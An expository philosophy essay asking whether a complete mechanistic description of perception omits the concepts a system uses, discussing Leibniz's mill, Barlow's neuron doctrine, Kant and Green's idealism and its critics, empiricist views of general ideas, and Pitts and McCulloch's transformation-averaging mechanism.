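# Whether a complete mechanistic description of perception leaves out the concepts a system uses

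## What a complete mechanistic description of perception contains

A frog snaps at a moving speck as prey, and a child calls a drawn figure a triangle. Nerve cells do this work, but a list of them would have no entry for "prey" or "triangle". Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about what this implies. Reductionists hold that using a general concept such as *triangle* consists in mechanisms and their relations to the world, so a full enough account of those leaves nothing out. Idealists, in a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant and T. H. Green, hold that perceiving anything requires concepts, which cannot be built from physical or sensory parts.

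### The triangle case

Suppose a camera over a table feeds a device that prints "triangle" when someone lays down a card with a triangle on it. It does this for large and small triangles, in the middle of the table or near the edge, and prints nothing for squares and circles. Such a device is realistic. In *How We Know Universals*, Pitts and McCulloch proposed a nerve mechanism that would recognise shapes regardless of their size.

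Suppose someone writes down everything about the device. The description would list every part, for example 10,000 light sensors and several thousand components behind them, along with the rule by which each part turns its input into its output. It would also include every connection and its strength, the state of every part at every moment, the light that fell on the sensors, and what the printer produced. Anyone with this description and enough time could work out what the device will print for a card it has never been shown.

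A *mechanistic description* specifies a system's parts, what each does and how they connect. A *functional description* specifies what a system or part does or is for, and leaves open what it is made of. "It picks out three-sided figures" is a functional description that fits the device equally well whether it is made of cogs, transistors or nerve cells. The two kinds of description overlap, because a mechanistic description includes what each part does.

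For a human brain, the list would include billions of nerve cells and the synapses between them, and nobody has such a list. *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) describes a synapse as the region where the outgoing fibre of one cell meets the receiving branches, or sometimes the body, of another. A signal there excites or inhibits the second cell, depending on the chemical messenger and the receptors.

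Engineers have a complete mechanistic description of an artificial neural network. *Selected aspects of complex, hypercomplex and fuzzy neural networks* (Kycia, Niemczynowicz and Jaworski, 2023) traces these networks back to mathematical models of a single nerve cell. The counterpart of the cell is a *unit*, which is usually a step in a calculation and not a physical object. A unit takes in numbers from other units and multiplies each by a *weight*, which is the strength of that connection. It adds up the products and a constant, then applies a simple rule to the total, commonly one that keeps positive totals and replaces all others with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the rule. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 2, the total is 0.5, and so is the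 activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, so engineers don't have to write a concept such as "three sides" into the network.

*Perception*, in the broad sense that covers frogs and devices, is the process by which a system takes in the state of its surroundings through senses or sensors. A *concept* is a way of classifying things that applies to many cases and that a system can use in judging and inferring. The device detects triangles, since it responds alike to many different cards, but it cannot use "triangle" in judging or inferring. It cannot infer that a triangle has three corners, or question whether a badly drawn figure is really a triangle. How much more it would need to have the concept is disputed.

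### Three kinds of omission

The device's description contains the word "triangle" only as eight printed letters. Whether this gap is serious depends on what kind of gap it is.

The description could have a mere *omission of wording*. Suppose it includes a proof, worked step by step through the earlier units, that unit 412 is active exactly when the outline on the sensors is a closed figure with three straight sides. The description then contains both the fact and the reason for it, and lacks only the word "triangle", which an editor could add.

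A description that keeps the numbers but leaves out the proof has an *omission of explanation*. The list still determines what the device prints for every card, since anyone can do the sums. But a small triangle in the corner and a large one in the middle may activate no sensors in common. A reader who works through a thousand cards will get the correct answer for each and still have no idea why the device groups those cards together.

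An *omission of fact* is harder to picture, because everything the device does follows from the list. One test is whether two devices could match in every entry and still differ in their concepts. Suppose one workshop built its device to find triangles, and another built an exact duplicate to find arrowheads, for a table where every triangular thing happened to be an arrowhead. Someone then puts down a paper triangle, and both devices print the same word. One might argue that the first is right and the second is mistaken. If so, something is true of the devices that their parts do not determine. Adding the history of the two workshops might determine it, in which case the description only left out physical facts from outside the devices. The idealist position requires a fact about concepts that no further physical information would supply.

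Being unable to see how the parts produce perception is easily mistaken for proof that they don't produce it, which confuses a missing explanation with a missing fact. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz openly made this inference in the early eighteenth century, and he had a reason for it.

### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, Leibniz called perception the passing state that represents "a multitude in the unity". A single state stands for many things at once, as a glance takes in a table and everything on it. The unity he had in mind was a monad, a simple substance with no parts. Perception in this sense need not be conscious, and Leibniz faulted Descartes's followers for ignoring perceptions we are unaware of.

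In section 17 of the *Monadology*, Leibniz asks the reader to suppose that a machine is built so that it can think, feel and perceive. If the machine were enlarged in proportion, a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts acting on one another and "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances and not to machines.

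Imagining the machine enlarged to the size of a mill does not prove anything by itself. Leibniz made the same point in a 1702 letter to the philosopher Pierre Bayle, using a watch and eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies. Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, argues that the mill adds no premise and only makes vivid what a mechanical explanation can use, which for Leibniz's opponents was size, shape and motion. The step from "cannot explain" to "does not have" rests on a view that Lodge shows Leibniz had held since at least 1669, that a body has no properties except those that derive from its nature. If a machine's nature consists only of size, shape and motion, and these cannot explain perception, then the machine does not perceive.

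Leibniz gives no reason in section 17 for the remaining premise, that parts pushing one another cannot explain perception. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, thinks that Leibniz was simply inviting the reader to look at the mill's machinery and agree. But Leibniz's judgment about what is inexplicable was not reliable. In the preface to his *New Essays*, a reply to John Locke, he similarly argued that matter cannot naturally attract other matter, because no pushing of particles could account for it. On that point Newton was right and Leibniz was wrong. Duncan does not claim that this mistake refutes the argument about minds, since physics beyond pushes and pulls may be no better at explaining thought. But it does make a bare report of "I can't see how" much weaker evidence. Leibniz himself wrote in 1702 that being unable to conceive a thing does not prove it impossible,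 unless one can show where it conflicts with reason.

Lodge takes that remark as a sign that Leibniz had a conflict in mind, and finds it in the definition of perception, which requires one undivided thing to do the representing, while a machine always divides into parts. This fits an example in the letter to Bayle, where Leibniz allowed that a mirror image, and perhaps a trace in the brain, can match its object very accurately, as a map matches a city, but denied that this accuracy makes the mirror perceive. On this reading the argument is tighter but unlikely to change anyone's mind, because, as Duncan points out, a materialist has no reason to accept at the outset that only a thing without parts can perceive. Lodge also finds a separate argument in other texts, that perceiving is an activity and mere matter is passive, which depends on conceiving of matter as wholly inert.

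Leibniz already knew the obvious reply to the mill. His letter to Bayle was partly an answer to the freethinker John Toland, who, by Leibniz's report, held that a certain organisation of matter can produce thought, and that the thought ends when the organisation does. The triangle device shows why this reply has some force. Each unit multiplies and adds, and a visitor who goes from unit to unit will find nothing to do with triangles. But if the weights are shuffled at random, the device will print its word for the wrong cards, even though the same units still do the same kind of sum. The pattern of connections made the device a triangle detector, and a visitor who inspects the units one at a time misses that pattern. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* makes a similar case that the effects of a nerve cell's activity depend on how the synapses are configured, because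 the configuration determines which incoming patterns will make the next cell fire.

The reply removes the evidence that the walk through the mill seemed to give, because a visitor who looks at the parts one by one would fail to find a perception whether or not the whole machine had one. It does not show that the machine perceives. Leibniz could say that his visitor was free to draw a plan of the entire works, and that the plan would show only more parts pushing one another. The reply does not affect the argument from unity, which rules out perception in every composite thing, however well organised. Toland's side still has to explain which organisation amounts to representing a triangle, and why that one.

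Leibniz's mill argument also covers more than concepts. He attributed perception to every simple substance, including those without memory or sensation, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* accordingly classes him as a panpsychist, someone who thinks that everything has a mind or something like one. He reserved reason and the knowledge of necessary truths for rational souls. If his argument worked, it would show that no machine represents anything, including triangles. Its failure would leave open a narrower argument that a machine can have representations of some kind, but its description still leaves out the *general* way of taking things.

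### The separate question about experience

Readers today often take Leibniz's mill as an argument about consciousness. Seeing red feels a certain way, and it is hard to explain why any arrangement of parts should feel like anything. Philosophers call this difficulty the explanatory gap.

Why perception feels like something is a different problem from the one about concepts. We can ask whether the triangle device has the concept *triangle*, and whether the list of its parts would show that it does, without supposing that it feels anything. Conversely, a person dizzy from spinning, in Leibniz's example, may feel a great deal while distinguishing nothing. A theory could explain how a system sorts, judges and infers without explaining why any of this feels like something.

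Some readings of section 17 merge the two problems. The historian of philosophy Margaret Wilson took Leibniz's target to be the unity of conscious experience, in which seeing green and smelling cabbage can belong to one experience. Lodge objects that Leibniz had defined perception three sections earlier in a way that does not require consciousness. The objection seems decisive as far as the text goes.

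### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In 1972 the British vision scientist Horace Barlow turned the "neuron doctrine" from a doctrine about anatomy into one about explanation. The name had originally referred to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's view that the nervous system consists of separate cells rather than one continuous net, which electron microscopy confirmed in the 1950s. Barlow's article, "Single Units and Sensation", set out five propositions that he called dogmas, which The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reprints. In the first, he made about as strong a claim for the list of parts as possible, writing that an account of what each nerve cell passes on to others and how it responds to what they pass to it "is a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system".

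Barlow's first dogma says that a description of what the cells do leaves out neither facts nor explanation. This goes further than the claim that only cells are at work in the brain. Someone can accept that the cells determine every fact and still find that a description of what they do explains very little. David Marr, a theorist of vision, took roughly that position against Barlow.

Barlow's fourth dogma is that perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of the very numerous high-level cells, each of which stands for a pattern of outside events about as complex as the events a word names. The fifth is that faster firing means greater certainty that the pattern is present. When a person saw a triangle, a few cells would then fire hard for triangles and a great many would stay quiet. Even so, according to *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional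 brain* (2018), Barlow criticised the idea of a "grandmother cell", a single cell reserved for one familiar person, because it neglects how one perception connects with others. The first dogma does not depend on the fourth, because even if the concept *triangle* were spread over a million cells, a description of what those cells do to one another could still be complete.

*Neurobiological reduction* separates a trivial neuron doctrine from a radical one, a distinction the philosophers Ian Gold and Daniel Stoljar drew in 1999. On the trivial version, nerve cells carry out what psychology describes, but psychology keeps its own explanations. On the radical version, the properties of the cells provide the explanations. Barlow's wording of the first dogma points to the radical version. Gold and Stoljar concluded that three arguments for that version all fail, which leaves it unsupported but does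 not show that it is false.

In a reply to them, Lau (1999) raised what looks like the more basic difficulty, that much depends on whether a biological description of the nervous system may use computational and representational terms. In the triangle example, if an entry in the list may read "this cell signals a corner", the list already gives what a state stands for, its *content*, and it is easy to believe that a full list would also cover triangles. If the entries may give only voltages and firing rates, Barlow's claim is bold, and somebody has to show how those measurements explain the cell's signalling a corner. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (2016), a later statement of the doctrine, allows higher-level explanations so long as they break down "without residue" into the interactions of individual cells, but an idealist would reply that this breakdown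 leaves out the concept.

Another problem is that Barlow's list is too short for brains. Hardcastle (2017), in *Neuron doctrine*, notes that brains also use patterns of activity averaged over groups of cells, and that genes, glial cells (the cells of the nervous system that are not neurons) and the internal structure of cells all affect how neurons respond. She still thinks an approximation of the doctrine is useful, and observes that it underlies most research on neural networks, which have discrete units and specific connections. An artificial network contains only its units, its weights and the rules for combining them. If someone looks through a full list of these and does not find the concept of a triangle, the reason cannot be missing data about the parts.

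## The idealist argument that perceiving already involves concepts

The idealist case for putting concepts before perception starts from Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). Kant held that the senses supply *intuitions*, or representations of single things, and that the understanding supplies concepts, which are general. He thought each needs the other, writing that "thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind."

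### Kant on concepts as rules

Kant took a concept to be a rule for putting things together, not a mental picture. The concept *triangle* is a rule for joining three straight lines into a closed figure, and someone who has the rule can apply it to triangles of all shapes. No picture fits every triangle, because any picture shows either one with three equal sides or one without. The concept *dog* is likewise a rule by which the imagination can sketch a four-footed animal without copying any particular dog.

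Kant thought perception needs such rules because the senses deliver their material bit by bit. One of his examples is counting. Someone who forgets each unit on reaching the next will never arrive at a number. Remembering the units is not enough, because the person also has to take them as belonging to one count.

Another example compares a person looking over a house with a person watching a ship drift downstream. Both have one view after another, so they can't tell from the succession alone which case they are in. Yet the first person takes the parts of the house to exist all at once, and could have seen them in a different order, while the second takes the ship to have moved, and could not have had the views in any other order. Kant argued that the observer of the ship applies the concept of a cause, a rule that fixes which state has to come first.

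Kant's readers disagree about how strong his claim was. His lectures on logic describe a man who sees a house from far off without knowing what houses are for. Kant says that this man has the same object before him as someone who recognises it as a dwelling, though he has only an intuition of it. So "blind" may mean only that one cannot judge what one sees. The British idealists took the stronger view that without concepts one does not see an object at all.

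### Green's argument in five steps

In *Prolegomena to Ethics*, published in 1883, the year after his death, Thomas Hill Green asked whether our knowledge of nature could itself be a part or product of nature. Green taught philosophy at Oxford, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green* describes him as the founding figure of British idealism. Kant had treated sensations as raw material that the mind receives from unknown "things in themselves" and then organises. Green denied that any such material exists. G. W. F. Hegel had earlier attacked mechanism as a form of explanation, but Green began with what it takes to know anything.

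He conceded that all the functions of the soul might have material conditions, and that materialists might turn out to be right about how to explain every particular fact. So he could have accepted a complete list of the parts of a human brain and what they do. But he argued that such a list presupposes something it cannot explain. His argument runs roughly as follows, with the sections of his book in brackets.

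1. A series of events is not awareness of the series. If A happens and then B, neither event is an awareness that B came after A (§16).
2. A sensation that stands in no relations is not a fact. Even to say that it came later than another, or was stronger, is to relate it to something, and relations exist only for a thinking subject that holds the related things together (§46).
3. The object that a person perceives is not the stimulus that causes the sensation, though people constantly confuse them (§§59–60).
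4. Psychologists who define perception as a synthesis of past sensations presuppose a subject who already treats those sensations as facts about one object (§§61–62).
5. Matter and motion, as we know them, consist of relations. Whatever makes relations possible cannot be one of the things related, so no natural condition can explain it (§9).

Green holds that a "self-distinguishing consciousness" makes them possible, by which he means a subject that distinguishes itself from whatever it is aware of. He places this consciousness outside time and space, and thinks each human mind is a limited form of it.

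Green writes of "thought" and "relations" more often than of concepts, but his argument bears on them. Taking A to come before B uses the general idea *before*, which applies to countless other pairs. Green drew the same distinction for resemblance in his 1874 commentary on Hume, *Introductions to Books I and II*: two feelings may resemble each other without anyone having the idea of resemblance. So a creature could have similar feelings whenever it encountered a triangle without classing the triangles together.

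### Awareness of a series

William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, rejected Green's idealism, but in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) he agreed that a succession of feelings is not in itself a feeling of succession. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks of his own word, none of them is thinking the whole sentence.

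But Green also claimed that awareness of a series can't be a product of the series. He argued that anything the events produced would come after them, whereas awareness of the events must be "equally present" to all of them. This argument confuses the time when an awareness occurs with the times it is about. A weather chart can show Monday's and Friday's temperatures together without having existed all week or having been produced by something outside time.

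Green's answer is that when someone understands a proposition in Euclid, the parts of what they understand do not follow one another in time, even though learning it took time and forgetting it will too. That is true of what the person understands, but it doesn't follow that whatever does the understanding is timeless, any more than a map is timeless because its towns do not follow one another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection. If one conscious state can have others as its object, the self could be a suitably ordered and connected set of experiences, with later ones about earlier ones, and nothing beyond the set would be needed. James suggested how a brain might do this. Brain processes overlap, so the fading trace of an earlier one remains when a later one peaks, and he thought this overlap gives us our sense of the recent past.

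An idealist can fairly ask why a strong process together with a weak one should amount to an awareness that one thing came first, rather than an awareness of two things happening now, one of them faint. James's proposal identifies brain processes that could underlie a sense of order, but it doesn't explain why the weak process represents something past. This gap in the explanation is no reason to place the perceiver outside time.

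Green also rejected the natural explanation that earlier events, of which nobody was aware, produced the awareness. He argued that a cause must either explain its effect or be something that experience shows regularly coming before it, and that events of which there is no consciousness can't enter experience at all. But a physiologist can record events in a patient's optic nerve of which the patient is unaware, and can find that they regularly come before the patient's report of a flash. Those events do enter someone's experience. Green would rightly point out that the physiologist's own awareness now needs explaining, but another physiologist could study it in the same way.

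### Whether relations need a mind

The argument depends mostly on the claim that relations exist only for a thinking subject. The idea that a mind must do the relating is much harder to accept than Green's claim that "an unrelated sensation cannot amount to a fact", which is easy to accept because anything one could say about a sensation would relate it to something else.

Green found in John Locke the claim that relations are the work of the mind. Locke also contrasted the work of the mind with what is real, and Green saw that these two views conflict. If both were true, nothing real could be described, because every description states relations. Green concluded that the work of the mind is real. But a reader could just as well conclude that relations are not the work of the mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this also avoids the sceptical result, without idealism.

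His own reason for siding with the mind is that a relation makes many things into one while they remain many, and that we know of nothing except a thinking consciousness that can do this. The argument relies on there being no alternative to consciousness, but his critics proposed several.

James thought that we feel relations as directly as we feel anything. He wrote that we should speak of a feeling of *and*, a feeling of *if* and a feeling of *but* as readily as of a feeling of blue or of cold. When thunder breaks a silence, we hear it as breaking the silence. James complained that Hume and the idealists both wrongly supposed that sensations come as separate atoms. This left Hume with no connections, and the idealists had to bring in a mind to supply them. If experience comes already connected, no such mind is needed to connect it.

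The complaint is not entirely fair to Green, who denied that "mere feeling" exists either in the world or in our awareness of it. He and James agreed that we experience things as already related, but disagreed about whether thought relates them. James seems right that nothing in the experience of thunder points to a separate act of relating. But the relations he says we feel are particular. Someone can hear this thunder break this silence without noticing that a shout in a library also breaks a silence. Noticing that requires a general idea, which Green had distinguished from feelings that resemble each other.

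G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell, who led the revolt against idealism at Cambridge, held that relations exist in the world and are not made by the mind. In "The Refutation of Idealism" (1903), Moore argued that when someone has a sensation of blue, the awareness is distinct from the blue. By the same reasoning, a person can be aware of a relation without having made it. Russell listed the immediate data of sense as patches of colour, sounds, tastes and so on "with certain spatio-temporal relations", so that relations are given along with the rest. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he gave the example of a listener who hears a chime of bells and, when the last bell sounds, can still have the whole chime in mind and perceive that the earlier bells came before the later ones.

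Russell also remarked that Edinburgh would be north of London even if there were no minds in the universe. The example doesn't refute Green. He would agree that the fact doesn't depend on you or me, but would say that it exists for the one consciousness that holds the whole world together. The example does shift the burden of proof to him, because almost everyone believes that Edinburgh would still be to the north, and his only reason for adding a universal mind is that he can't see how two cities could be related without one. Leibniz relied on the same kind of reason when he argued that matter cannot naturally attract matter.

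The future Prime Minister Arthur Balfour also took issue with Green in *Green's Metaphysics of Knowledge* (1884), published in the journal *Mind*, where the opening part of the *Prolegomena* had appeared two years before. In *The Foundations of Belief* (1895), he objected that if a sensation without relations is nothing to us, then relations with nothing to relate are equally empty.

Green had already granted much of this, since he says that mere thought is as much an abstraction as mere feeling and that neither produces the other. But if feeling and thought depend on each other, it is hard to see why the principle behind nature should be called a consciousness. One could as reasonably say that there are related things and that neither the things nor their relations come first.

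### The stimulus and what someone sees

Green points out that when someone sees a coloured light, a vibration of the ether acting on the optic nerve causes the sensation, but nobody sees the vibration. A scientist may know about the ether, but that knowledge is part of how the scientist understands the light and does not make the vibration visible. Physicists have since given up the ether, but Green's point does not depend on it. Likewise, a record of the light that falls on every sensor in the triangle device is not a record of triangles.

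Green concludes from this that the object perceived lies "wholly within consciousness", because he overlooks a third candidate. When a botanist looks at a flower, the flower is distinct from both the light striking the eye and the botanist's way of taking the flower. So the fact that the flower isn't the light doesn't show that it is in the botanist's mind. Green says that perceivers can't make up objects as they please, and that the botanist grasps only a fragment of the flower's real nature. An ordinary realist would agree, and would add that the rest of the flower's nature needs no mind to sustain it.

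Green's criticism of George Henry Lewes is better. Lewes, a psychologist and critic, had defined the perception of an animal or a flower as the synthesis of all the sensations we have had of the object. Green asked what the synthesis combines. Suppose that seeing a red apple revives a faint taste of sweetness. If the old feeling comes back and mixes with the new one, the result is another feeling, and the person has not yet taken the apple to be sweet. To do that, the person has to combine the fact that this thing looks red with the fact that a thing like this would taste sweet if bitten. By saying "of the object", Lewes assumed what he needed to explain, which is how someone assigns the various sensations to one thing.

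In his view, feelings that merely combine lose their separateness, whereas the qualities of a perceived object stay distinct while belonging to one object. The apple is both red and sweet, but its redness is not its sweetness. A good theory of perception has to account for this, and one that mentions only the association of feelings does not.

Green, however, assumed that there were only two possibilities: feelings that fuse, and facts that a self-conscious subject holds together. A card index suggests a third. Its card for apples has "red" on one line and "sweet" on another, and the two entries stay separate while belonging to one card. The index perceives nothing, and its entries mean something only because people use them. But a mechanism can keep qualities distinct while attaching them to one item, so that feature alone does not require a mind outside nature.

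### Explaining knowledge from within nature

Green argues that materialists who explain consciousness by matter and motion are using a product of consciousness to explain consciousness. Matter and motion can explain something to us only as we know them, he says, and we know them only through consciousness.

The concepts needed to explain something need not be among its causes. A geologist needs the concept of pressure to explain how the Alps rose, but that concept played no part in raising them. The same is true when the thing being explained is the having of concepts, though that case may seem different. A psychologist who explains how a child comes to classify figures as triangles must have many concepts, including that of a triangle, but the psychologist's concepts are not among the causes of the child's learning.

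Green would reply that a cause lying beyond all consciousness is unknown, and that "nothing can be known by help of reference to the unknown". That objection is fair against Kant's things in themselves, about which Kant said we can know nothing, but not against nerve cells, about which people know a good deal. People have to think about nerve cells to know about them, but that doesn't make the cells depend on being thought about. To rule out a natural explanation of knowledge, Green needs the claim that the relations among the cells exist only for a mind, which James, Moore and Russell rejected.

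### A cell that responds to order

A nerve circuit is a harder test of Green's argument than a weather chart, because it can respond differently depending on the order of events. In 1965 Horace Barlow and the physiologist William Levick published a study of cells in the rabbit's retina that respond to movement in one direction. Such a cell fires strongly when a spot of light moves one way across its part of the visual field and hardly at all when the spot moves back. Barlow and Levick also flashed light at two neighbouring places, A and B, in turn. A flash at A and then at B gave a stronger response than a flash at B and then at A, although the same light had reached the same two places.

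They traced the difference mainly to inhibition. In their scheme, each place on the retina sends the cell an excitatory signal and, after a short delay, sends a blocking signal to the pathway of its neighbour on one side. Suppose A is B's neighbour on that side. If the light moves from B to A, the blocking signal from B reaches A's pathway just as A is lit and stops A's signal. If the light moves from A to B, A's signal has already passed when the blocking signal arrives. In simplified form, A's pathway passes a signal at time t only when A is lit at t and B was not lit at t − d, where d is the delay. A row of such pathways makes the cell respond to movement in one direction and not the other.

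A list of these parts and their timings completely explains why the cell treats the two orders differently. Nothing in the circuit stands outside time. The delayed signal is a trace of the earlier flash and is still on its way when the later flash happens, so the order of two past events affects a single present state. The circuit therefore shows that a physical thing can respond to how events are related, not only to each event separately.

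Green allows that a plant might be said to "experience" a succession of changes in the atmosphere, and that such experience can alter how an organism reacts to a stimulus. But he insists that this differs from the experience that gives knowledge, and he describes the difference as one between change and consciousness of change.

The rabbit's cell illustrates the gap. Its output is a burst of firing in which the flashes at A and B no longer appear as two things. The simplified rule even lets a signal through when A is lit and B never is, and the real cells can fire when a stationary spot goes on or off. So one can't tell from the burst whether there were two events, let alone which came first. The physiologist who knows where the flashes were can see that the cell is responding to their order, but in Green's terms this relation is a fact about the cell and not a fact *for* the cell.

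To grasp the relation as a relation, a system would also have to keep A and B distinct while connecting them, and be able to represent the reverse order using the same two items. It would have to treat *before* as a general relation, so that it could apply it to other pairs and, given that A came before B and B came before C, infer that A came before C.

The cell does none of this, but it is only one small circuit. Suppose the engineers give the triangle device a log that records each card and when it appeared, and a program that answers questions about which card came first and draws inferences of the kind just described. The log keeps its items separate, and the program uses one procedure for every pair. The program's answers depend on how the entries are ordered, whether or not anyone reads them, which counts against an idealist's claim that the entries are related only for people who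 read the log. If something is still missing, it can't be presence at several times at once. The idealist would have to object that the program's way of using the entries is not enough to give it the concept *before*.

### Green's argument without the eternal consciousness

Green introduced a consciousness outside time partly to account for learning. The relations that make up a fact exist before anyone discovers it, so if relations exist only for a consciousness, some consciousness must have held them all along. He compares learning with reading, where a general awareness that sentences have a meaning helps the reader grasp a particular one. But readers get that awareness from learning to read, and an expectation acquired this way can guide later experience without an eternal mind. Undiscovered facts don't need an eternal mind either if relations can hold without anyone being aware of them.

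Some of Green's interpreters have tried to keep his argument while dropping some of the claims that accompanied it. In *Thomas Hill Green and the Philosophical Foundations of Politics*, Tyler (1996) argues that the religious aspects of the eternal consciousness are dispensable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green makes a more modest claim in some passages, that only structured experience can be a basis for knowledge. This is much weaker than the claim that facts depend on a mind, and it can be true even if Moore and Russell are right about relations. Wilfrid Sellars later defended a related claim without appealing to an eternal consciousness.

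Green illustrates the modest claim with an engine driver who misreads a signal. The driver's disordered vision is as real as anyone's, and a physiologist could trace its causes just as fully. But the driver is wrong, because he takes what he sees as a sign of how things are on the line. Green adds that a creature with the same disordered vision could not make this kind of mistake if it didn't take what it saw as a sign of anything.

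A list of what each cell in the driver's visual system did would explain his sensation and what he did with the lever, but the list alone would not show which of those events amounted to his taking the line to be clear, or why that should count as an error. A reductionist has to say what organisation and history make some of those events count as taking the line to be clear, and make doing so an error. What remains of Green's argument does not rule out an answer.

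## How a mechanism can respond to a general form

Before Kant, the British empiricists had trouble explaining general concepts. They held that the mind gets all its materials from experience, but experience supplies only particular things. Every triangle anyone has seen, for example, had a definite shape and size.

### The general idea of a triangle

John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) that it takes "some pains and skill" to form the general idea of a triangle, because the triangle must not be equilateral, isosceles or scalene, "but all and none of these at once". He admitted that such a thing cannot exist, and took our need for such ideas as a sign of the mind's imperfection.

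George Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), quoted this passage and invited readers to check whether they had any such idea. He was sure he did not. Any hand he imagined had some particular shape and colour, and any man he imagined was tall, short or middle-sized. An image of a triangle with no particular shape would be impossible.

Berkeley thought that a particular idea could serve as a general one by standing for others of its kind. For example, a geometer who shows how to cut a line in two may draw a black line an inch long, and that line stands for all lines. Berkeley also explained why a proof about one figure can apply to others. Suppose someone proves, from a drawing of a right-angled isosceles triangle, that its angles add up to two right angles. The proof doesn't use the right angle or the equality of the two sides, so it also holds for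 triangles without them.

That is a good account of why the geometer is entitled to the general conclusion, but it doesn't explain how the geometer can treat the drawing as a sample of triangles and not of right-angled triangles. In a passage added in 1734, Berkeley conceded that we can consider a figure "merely as triangular", without attending to its particular angles and sides. A theory of general concepts has to explain this ability.

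David Hume, in "Of abstract ideas" in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), sided with Berkeley and added a psychological account. In his account, when we notice that several objects resemble one another, we give them the same name. Hearing the name later calls up an image of one of them and a habit of calling up others as we need them. If we picture an equilateral triangle and then claim that all triangles have equal angles, scalene and isosceles triangles "immediately crowd in upon us" and show that the claim is false.

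Hume held that a thought is general because of what the thinker is ready to do with the image. The same image of an equilateral triangle an inch high can serve for thinking about figures, triangles or equilateral triangles, depending on the habits that go with it. A mechanism could have this kind of generality, since a machine can be disposed to do things it is not now doing. But Hume said little about how habit brings the right cases to mind. He appealed to resemblance, but everything resembles everything else in some respect. He called the power that collects the ideas "a kind of magical faculty in the soul" and thought that human understanding could not explain it.

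### Averaging over transformations

In 1947 the logician Walter Pitts and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave a partial mathematical account of how a network of nerve cells could respond to a general form. They described a figure by the transformations that leave it the same figure. A square, for example, remains a square when it moves across the visual field or changes size.

Their recipe starts with any rule f that assigns a number to a pattern of active cells. The mechanism applies every transformation T in G to the incoming pattern φ, works out f for each result, and takes the average:

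a = (1/N) × the sum of f[Tφ] over every T in G.

A ring of six cells illustrates how this works. The cells are numbered 0 to 5 in order, so cell 5 is next to cell 0, and the allowed transformations are the six turns that move a pattern round by 0 to 5 places. Let f be 1 if cells 0 and 1 are both active, and 0 otherwise. If only cells 2 and 3 are active, a turn of four places moves the pattern to cells 0 and 1, where f is 1. For the other five turns f is 0, so the average of f over the six turns is 1/6. Every other pair of neighbours also gives 1/6, because exactly one turn moves it to cells 0 and 1. If only cells 0 and 2 are active, no turn makes them neighbours, so the average is 0.

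The rule f checks only two fixed cells, so on its own it would miss a pair of active neighbours anywhere else. The average shows that two neighbours are active but not where they are.

Turning the pattern before the mechanism receives it doesn't change the average. Suppose the pattern has already moved two places. When the mechanism applies its six turns, the pattern will have moved 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 places in all. Six places is once round the ring, and seven is the same as one. So the mechanism gets the same six patterns in a different order, and the order doesn't affect the average.

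The general proof has the same form. If an allowed transformation S acts first, the mechanism averages f[TSφ] instead of f[Tφ]. Each TS is itself an allowed transformation, and two different T's never give the same TS, because S can be undone. So as T runs through the set, TS does too, and the average a stays the same. This works only if any two allowed transformations done in a row are also an allowed transformation, and each can be undone by an allowed transformation. Mathematicians call such a set a *group*. If the ring allowed only turns of 0, 1 and 2 places, the proof would fail, and the average would be 1/3 with cells 5 and 0 active but 0 with cells 2 and 3 active.

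Pitts and McCulloch said that G may always be taken as a finite group, because nerve cells are separate units. That is true for the ring, but it doesn't follow for changes of size. Shrinking a figure on a sheet of cells loses detail that enlarging it again won't restore, and enlarging a figure may push part of it off the sheet. A real mechanism of this kind could therefore be insensitive to size only approximately and within limits.

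A single average also loses too much information. It is 0 when cells 0 and 2 are active, and also when cells 0 and 3, which lie opposite each other, are active. Pitts and McCulloch therefore proposed an array of averages, each from a different f. A second rule that checks for cells 0 and 2 gives 1/6 for the first pair and 0 for the opposite pair. The choice of rules also determines which figures the mechanism treats as the same. Cells 0, 1 and 3 form the mirror image of cells 0, 2 and 3. Rules that check two cells at a time give the same averages for both figures, while a rule that checks for cells 0, 1 and 3 together gives 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second.

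The set of transformations matters even more. Shifts, rotations and changes of size can turn an equilateral triangle only into other equilateral triangles. If the set also includes stretching and slanting, it can turn an equilateral triangle into a triangle of any shape, but never into anything other than a triangle. A mechanism that averaged over this larger set would respond alike to equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles, and with suitable rules f it would also distinguish them from squares. Locke thought that a general idea had to combine inconsistent shapes in one picture. The averaging mechanism doesn't need such a picture, because it processes one definite triangle at a time and discards the differences between them.

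### How nerve cells might do it

The most direct way to build this is to copy the sheet of cells once for each transformation and wire each copy to display the input transformed that way. Separate circuits then compute f for each copy, and a final cell adds up the results. Pitts and McCulloch thought this would usually take too many nerve cells to be plausible.

The improved design uses fewer cells by handling the transformed patterns one at a time. The copies stay silent until an extra signal sweeps through them in turn. One shared sheet displays each transformed pattern, and a single circuit computes f for each and accumulates the results.

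Pitts and McCulloch applied the scheme to hearing. Tones of different pitch reach different places along a strip of the brain's hearing area, with octaves equally spaced, as on a piano keyboard. Playing a chord in a higher key therefore moves the whole pattern along the strip without changing the distances within it. Averaging over such shifts would give the same result for the chord at any pitch. They suggested that the alpha rhythm, a regular wave of electrical activity in the brain, was the signal that swept through the shifted copies of the pattern.

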